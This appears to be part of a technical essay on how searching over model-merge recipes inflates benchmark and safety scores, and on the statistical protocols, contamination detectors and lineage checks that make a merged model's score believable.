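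Two safety tests may agree only weakly because they cover different sides of a broad concept such as bias. That is still a problem for anyone who wants to use one safety number in a fitness score. Wang, Han and colleagues ran 18 models on three benchmarks for AI agents, and Llama 3.1 8B came first at not carrying out harmful tasks but last at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. A search that started from this model would look successful on the first test but begin in last place on the second.

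Their study also shows why a claim that merging trades one kind of safety for another needs evidence from more than a handful of merges. The two abilities seemed to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

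None of these studies was about merges, and correlations between unrelated models may not hold within one family. The lesson that carries over best comes from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which points out that a more capable model can be more dangerous because it can help with things that a weak model can't do. If a search makes a merge better at chemistry without changing its refusal rate, the safety score stays the same, but each failure may do more harm.

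### A perfect score on 300 prompts

Luck inflates the top merge's safety score, as it does any other score. If any two of 100 equally safe merges disagree on 10% of 400 prompts, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.8 points safer than it is. Safety is also harder to test because people care most about rare failures, and a merge that fails rarely can easily show no failures in a test.

Suppose a merge gives a harmful answer to 1% of the prompts it might meet. Its chance of getting through 300 randomly chosen prompts without a failure is

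$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. For one merge chosen in advance, a clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Now suppose a search produces 100 such merges and their results are independent. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

$$1-(1-0.049)^{100} \approx 0.993$$

Suppose a search tests 100 merges on 300 safety prompts, and each merge independently has a 1% chance of failing each prompt. On average, about five merges will pass every prompt by chance. The search can pick any of these and report no failures, although the merge is no safer than the 95 or so that failed at least one prompt.

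The results of real merges won't be independent, though. Imagine that some of the dangerous prompts defeat every merge, while the rest of each merge's failures are its own. The failure rate stays at 1%:

| Share of failures common to all merges | Chance that at least one looks perfect | Average number that look perfect when any do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 5 |
| Half | 22% | 22 |
| Nine tenths | 7% | 74 |
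| All | 5% | 100 |

When the merges are similar, a false perfect score is less likely, because a single prompt that triggers their shared weakness will make them all fail. But if the 300 prompts happen to miss that weakness, many merges pass together. Someone who sees 74 clean results out of 100 may take them as strong confirmation, even though they provide little more evidence than a single clean result.

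It is hard to say which row is realistic. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the four merge methods gave harmful-answer rates within 3.5 percentage points of each other. This suggests that the merges were quite similar, though two merges with the same failure rate can fail on different prompts. The methods also had only one parent's changes to add, which left little room for their results to differ. In the Amazon study, which used five parents, the choice of method changed the refusal rate by 50 points.

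Similarity between merges also helps only if they fail consistently on particular prompts. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 99 times and comply once. If every prompt has that 1% chance of failure, even 100 identical copies of one merge will give independent results, and at least one copy will almost certainly show no failures.

The union bound gives a limit that holds however similar the merges are, provided the 100 recipes were fixed in advance. To be 95% sure that no merge with a failure rate above $p$ gets a perfect score on $n$ prompts, we need

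$$100\,(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

With 300 prompts, this rules out only failure rates above 2.5%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 760 prompts, and an adaptive search such as CMA-ES needs even more. These limits apply only to the prompts as written. Ma and colleagues found that a low rate of harmful answers to fixed prompts did not predict how well a merge would resist people who adapt their requests to get around its refusals.

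## What checks would make a merged model's score believable?

The most convincing check is to test the merge and its best parent once, at the end, on the same set of questions, all newer than any of the merge's ancestors. A developer can plan this test before starting a search, and someone who downloads a finished merge can run a version of it, but the downloader can't find out how many recipes the developer tried. Software that looks for leaked questions helps less than its published accuracy suggests, because hardly anyone has tested it on merges.

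### A test protocol

A developer who wants a believable score could work in this order:

1. Before the search, divide the questions into a search set, a selection set and a final test set. Keep near-copies of a question in the same set.
2. Run the search on the search set and count every recipe it scores, including those from abandoned runs.
3. Score the best few merges on the selection set and choose one. Choose the best parent on the selection set as well.
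4. Score the same number of recipes drawn at random from the range the search could reach, and choose a winner in the same way.
5. Give the final test once to the chosen merge, the chosen parent and the random-recipe winner. Publish the results, the search scores and the number of recipes.

A search needs a selection set because luck partly decides the order of its top merges. But choosing a winner on the selection set inflates the winner's score there too, so the developer still needs a final set to score it. For example, the best of five equally good merges that disagree on 10% of 500 questions would gain about 1.2 points by chance.

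If a developer dislikes the final result, adjusts the recipe and tests again, the final set becomes another selection set. On 1,500 questions, luck adds about 0.3 points to the score of the better of two such merges, and about 1.1 points to the best of 20.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A developer has 3,000 newly written maths questions and uses 1,000 for the search, 500 for selection and 1,500 for the final test. CMA-ES scores 100 recipes. In the final test, the chosen merge and the best parent do as follows:

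| | Parent right | Parent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merge right | 840 | 120 |
| Merge wrong | 75 | 465 |

The merge scores 64.0% and the parent 61.0%. Only the 195 questions on which they differ affect the gap. If the merge alone is right on $b$ of $n$ questions and the parent alone on $c$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The merge's 3-point lead has a standard error of 0.93 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points. This interval is paired, meaning it compares the two models question by question. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give an interval from −0.5 to 6.5, so the developer could not rule out that the merge is no better.

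Now suppose the random-recipe winner scores 63.2%. The searched merge is right on 75 questions that the random winner gets wrong, and the random winner is right on 63 that the searched merge gets wrong. The searched merge therefore leads by 0.8 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.3. Merging these parents and picking a good recipe helped, but there is no good evidence that CMA-ES did better than random draws. The interval covers only the luck of which questions were sampled. Either search might find a better or worse recipe on another run, so a fair comparison would repeat both several times.

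The search scores show how much the merge's lead shrank. If the merge scored 65.8% in the search and the parent 61.2%, its lead fell from 4.6 points to 3.0. That 1.6-point drop is believable, because luck would add about 1.8 points to the top score among 100 equally good merges that disagree on 10% of 1,000 questions.

Few published comparisons disclose this much. *FusionEval* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. They trained specialists in maths, code, science, following instructions and using tools, combined them with many methods, and listed how many settings they tried for each: 30 for TIES and DARE, ten for task arithmetic, and none for simple averaging. They also warn that their full evaluation is "not an independent held-out test", because they had chosen the settings on some of the same questions.

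The maths scores are the most exposed to overfitting, because the tuning used all 60 of the competition maths problems in the full evaluation. It used only 51 of the 4,441 tool-use tasks, and didn't use three of the eight benchmarks at all. The extra tries don't seem to have decided the ranking, though. Localize-and-Stitch, which had fixed settings, kept more of the specialists' performance on average than TIES or DARE did at both of the main model sizes.

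Cai and colleagues also report each merge's worst benchmark, which is good practice. On the smaller model, task arithmetic kept 91% of the specialists' performance on average but only 47% in tool use.

### Limiting the damage from repeated testing

A leaderboard can't ask everyone to test only once, but it can reveal less each time. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a rule for competitions. The organiser keeps a participant's best published score $R$ and chooses a step size $\eta$. When a new entry scores $S$, the published score becomes

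$$R_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} S \text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } S > R + \eta \\ R & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A participant whose entry falls short learns only that it fell short, so tiny differences in score can't guide the next attempt. Each rise in the published score must be at least $\eta$, so the score can rise at most about $1/\eta$ times. This limits the number of possible histories enough for the union bound to cover them all. For $k$ entries and $n$ test examples, the worst-case error grows roughly with $(\ln(k)/n)^{1/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ when random-guessing models are combined by vote on an ordinary leaderboard.

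This is a big improvement for large $k$, but it doesn't help much on small benchmarks. For 100 entries and 817 questions, even with the best choice of $\eta$, the formula guarantees only that the published score is within about 35 points of the true score.

In practice the rule does much better than that. A second version sets the step to one standard error of the paired difference between the new entry and the previous best, which is 1.1 points for two merges that disagree on 10% of 817 questions. Blum and Hardt attacked this version with a vote of this kind, using 4,000 questions for the public score. An ordinary leaderboard soon showed a large false gain, but the Ladder's error stayed about as small as the best random entry's gain from luck.

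They also reran 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle competition and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. That competition had little overfitting, so the rerun shows that the rule does little harm to a reliable ranking, but not that it would have prevented an unreliable one.

The reusable holdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, suits a recipe search more directly. The developer searches on an open set, and only a program can access a second, hidden set. For each recipe, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the open score and nothing else. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. It can do this a fixed number of times, after which it returns no more scores. The number of recipes it can check grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as not too many of them overfit.

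In a variable-selection experiment on pure noise, a classifier appeared over 63% accurate on an ordinary holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. The reusable holdout prevented this false gain.

However, its threshold in that experiment was 4 percentage points. The searches by Jiang and colleagues had inflated scores by only 2 to 3 points, so a program with that threshold would usually not have flagged them. A smaller threshold requires a much larger guarded set.

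Public model leaderboards have practical reasons to avoid both methods. Both require secret answers, and the Open LLM Leaderboard used public benchmarks that anyone could run. Visitors also want a score for every model, including those that don't beat a record, and a permanent leaderboard can't stop scoring models when a budget runs out. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. People who merged each other's models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were in effect one participant with thousands of accounts. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter variant that avoids this problem by using one ladder for each rank instead of each team.

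### Can software detect leaked questions in a merge?

In the winter of 2023–24, Hugging Face tried a check that compared a suspect model with a reference model, normally the one it was built from. A user pointed out in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* that this requires knowing the model's lineage. For the merge trinity-v1, another user chose the original Mistral 7B as the reference and got a GSM8K contamination score of 0.95 out of 1. Someone else in the discussion had suggested checking any model above 0.9 by hand.

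That tool now looks unreliable. Dekoninck and colleagues ran what appears to be the same program, at its recommended threshold of 0.85, on 61 models they had deliberately contaminated. It caught only ten, while their own method, ConStat, caught 60. But ConStat detects scores that don't carry over to other questions, whatever the cause, so a positive result on a searched merge could mean leaked questions, luck or benchmark specialisation.

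A newer method looks for signs of familiarity instead. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, call it CoDeC. It measures how much probability a model gives to the text of a benchmark question, first alone and then with another question from the same benchmark placed before it. An unfamiliar benchmark usually becomes easier to predict after an example. If the model has already learned the benchmark's style and wording, the example adds little and can disrupt what it has memorised. The CoDeC score is the share of questions for which the example lowers the model's confidence:

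$$S_{\text{CoDeC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\log p(x_i \mid \text{example}) < \log p(x_i)\big]$$

where $\log p$ is averaged over the words of question $x_i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a dataset the model trained on gets a higher score than one it didn't train on. CoDeC reached 99.9%, while three older methods reached between 76% and 90%. They treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning sign and scores between 60% and 80% as ambiguous. About 100 questions are enough for a stable result.

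CoDeC's 99.9% applies to telling whole datasets apart, not to identifying leaked test questions. After a model was fine-tuned on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score also became very high on MMLU questions it had not seen. A maths model trained only on GSM8K's legitimate training split would therefore probably look contaminated on the test split, and so might its merges. Heavy chat training can also make the scores unreliable. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, so a test of merged chat models should include a dataset too recent for any of them to have seen.

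People have run contamination detectors on merged models such as trinity-v1, but apparently nobody has built merges with known leaks and measured how many a detector catches. Dekoninck and colleagues don't say whether the three leaderboard models they examined were merges, and the CoDeC experiments covered training and fine-tuning.

Contamination detectors may or may not work on merged models. Zaman and colleagues found that averaging models erases much of what only one parent memorised but keeps what all the parents share. A detector that looks for memorised text should therefore often miss test data that leaked into one parent, and do better when the data leaked into the base model the parents share. Familiarity with a benchmark's style may survive merging better than exact answers do, which would help CoDeC, but this is a guess.

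Later training can also hide a leak. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the more reinforcement learning a model gets after contamination, the harder the contamination is to detect. One detection method in that study, which compares each question with slightly altered versions, fell from an AUC of 50.7% to 47.3%, though it was barely better than guessing (50%) to begin with.

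A model that recites the test is easier to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every recited question wrong. Of four base models tested on 20 benchmarks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest ordinary average, at 85.2, but the lowest Anti-Hack average, at 68.6. The score overcorrects, because the model might have solved some of the recited questions anyway. It also misses leaks that the model can't recite word for word. But the check needs no reference model, so someone planning a merge could run it on the shared base first.

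Benchmark makers can also prepare for leaks. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes rewording questions so that they carry a hidden statistical pattern that can be detected in models trained on them. The evidence gets stronger the more often the questions appear in the training data. The method doesn't help with older benchmarks, and merging might weaken the pattern.

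### Disclosing and checking lineage

A useful disclosure would list every ancestor model, its exact version, its training data, and whether that data included benchmark questions. In the Nectar discussion, a user proposed that Hugging Face require this before accepting a model. Testers could then check a few popular ancestors instead of every descendant. Hugging Face replied that model pages could already list a single base model and that a better system for merges was coming.

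*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 32-billion-weight base model that includes a merge of two training runs that differed only in their random seed. The merge beat the two runs by 2.9 and 1.6 points in maths. Olmo 3's developers had also removed benchmark questions from the training data, including those from the benchmarks' training splits, and measured the effect. Some scores fell, which suggests that leaks had inflated them, but at least one rose, probably because the leaked copies had a different format from the test. The removal was incomplete, since Spiesberger and colleagues still found near-duplicates in the data. The merge would still be a good subject for testing detectors, because its parents are known and its data is published.

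When the weights are public, an outsider can check a stated recipe. If someone made the merge by task arithmetic, its total change from the base is a weighted sum of its parents' changes, so the coefficients are the solution to

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\Big\lVert(\theta_{\text{merged}}-\theta_{\text{base}})-\sum_i\lambda_i(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{base}})\Big\rVert^2$$

A merged model has billions of weights, but fitting them to the parents' weights involves only a few unknown coefficients. If the stated parents and method are right, the fit leaves little more than rounding error. A large remainder points to a missing parent, a different method or later fine-tuning. If the recipe has separate coefficients for each layer, the same fit works one layer at a time. Layer stacking is even easier to check, because the copied layers match their originals exactly.

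A rougher test needs only one suspected ancestor. It calculates the cosine between the merge's change and the ancestor's change, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Cai and colleagues used this measure to study why merges lose tool use, but it can also indicate ancestry. If $m$ parents have unrelated changes of equal size, an even merge has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{m}$ with each, or 0.71 for two parents and 0.5 for four. A high cosine doesn't prove direct descent, because two merges that share an ancestor also resemble each other.

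Someone could hide a merge's origins from both tests by reordering the units within each layer, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. An investigator could then compare the models' outputs instead and look for an unusual number of identical wrong answers. This is weaker evidence, because unrelated models often choose the same plausible wrong option. The investigator would need to test several unrelated models of similar accuracy to find out how much agreement is normal.

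Even a complete record of the models behind a merge shows only where benchmark data might have leaked in, as in the SOLAR case, so the merge itself still needs testing.

### Private, rotating and freshly written tests

When Hugging Face explained to gate369 why it hid merges, it mentioned private and rotating question sets as options under study. Each has drawbacks:

| Test set | Cost | Main weakness |
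|---|---|---|
| Private: the organiser never publishes the questions | The organiser must run every model itself | Outsiders can't check the questions for errors, and repeated entries can still overfit |
| Rotating: new questions replace old ones on a schedule | Writing never ends, and older models need retesting | Scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable |
| Freshly written: new questions for one evaluation | Writing and checking hundreds of questions | A change in difficulty can look like overfitting, and the questions are fresh only until someone publishes them |

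Private tests suit merges fairly well because the organiser can download the weights and run the model offline, so its maker never sees the questions. But if the organiser publishes exact scores for unlimited entries, a search can still optimise against those scores. Kaggle avoids this by withholding the final ranking until the competition ends. A permanent leaderboard has no end date, so it would need to rotate its questions instead.

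Fresh questions cost less when a language model writes them. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write about 1,000 for each benchmark. They warn that such questions may include more wrong answers and are probably easier for the model that wrote them. ConStat's reference models correct for a general change in difficulty, but not for an advantage to one model.

### What an outsider can check

Suppose a merge is already public and its maker has published only the recipe and a high score. The available checks expose different parts of that score:

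| Check | What it can expose | Can an outsider run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unused questions from the same benchmark | Selection inflation | Only if the maker says which questions the search used |
| New questions in the same style | Selection inflation and inherited contamination together | Yes |
| A different test of the same skill | Benchmark specialisation, as well as the other two | Yes |
| CoDeC or the recitation test | Signs of contamination, but not its effect on the score | Yes, with the weights |
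| Lineage and weight comparison | Possible sources of contamination | Yes, if the ancestors are still available |
| Number of recipes scored | How much luck to expect | No, the maker has to disclose it |
| Random recipes with the same budget | Whether the search method added anything | Yes, with the parents and enough computing power |

For most people, the best first check is to write new questions in the same style as the benchmark, then test the merge, its parents and a few models from other families on both the old and new questions. If the merge's score drops more on the new questions than the other families' scores do, and its parents' scores don't, this suggests that the search overfit the benchmark. A similar extra drop in the parents suggests that benchmark questions leaked into their training data. Rewording the old questions is not enough, since it missed some leaks in Xiao and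 Cheng's study.

The main obstacle is the number of new questions needed. If a merge and its parent disagree on 10% of questions, 200 new ones give a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too large to confirm a three-point lead. The tester needs about 870 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point lead at the usual 5% significance level.
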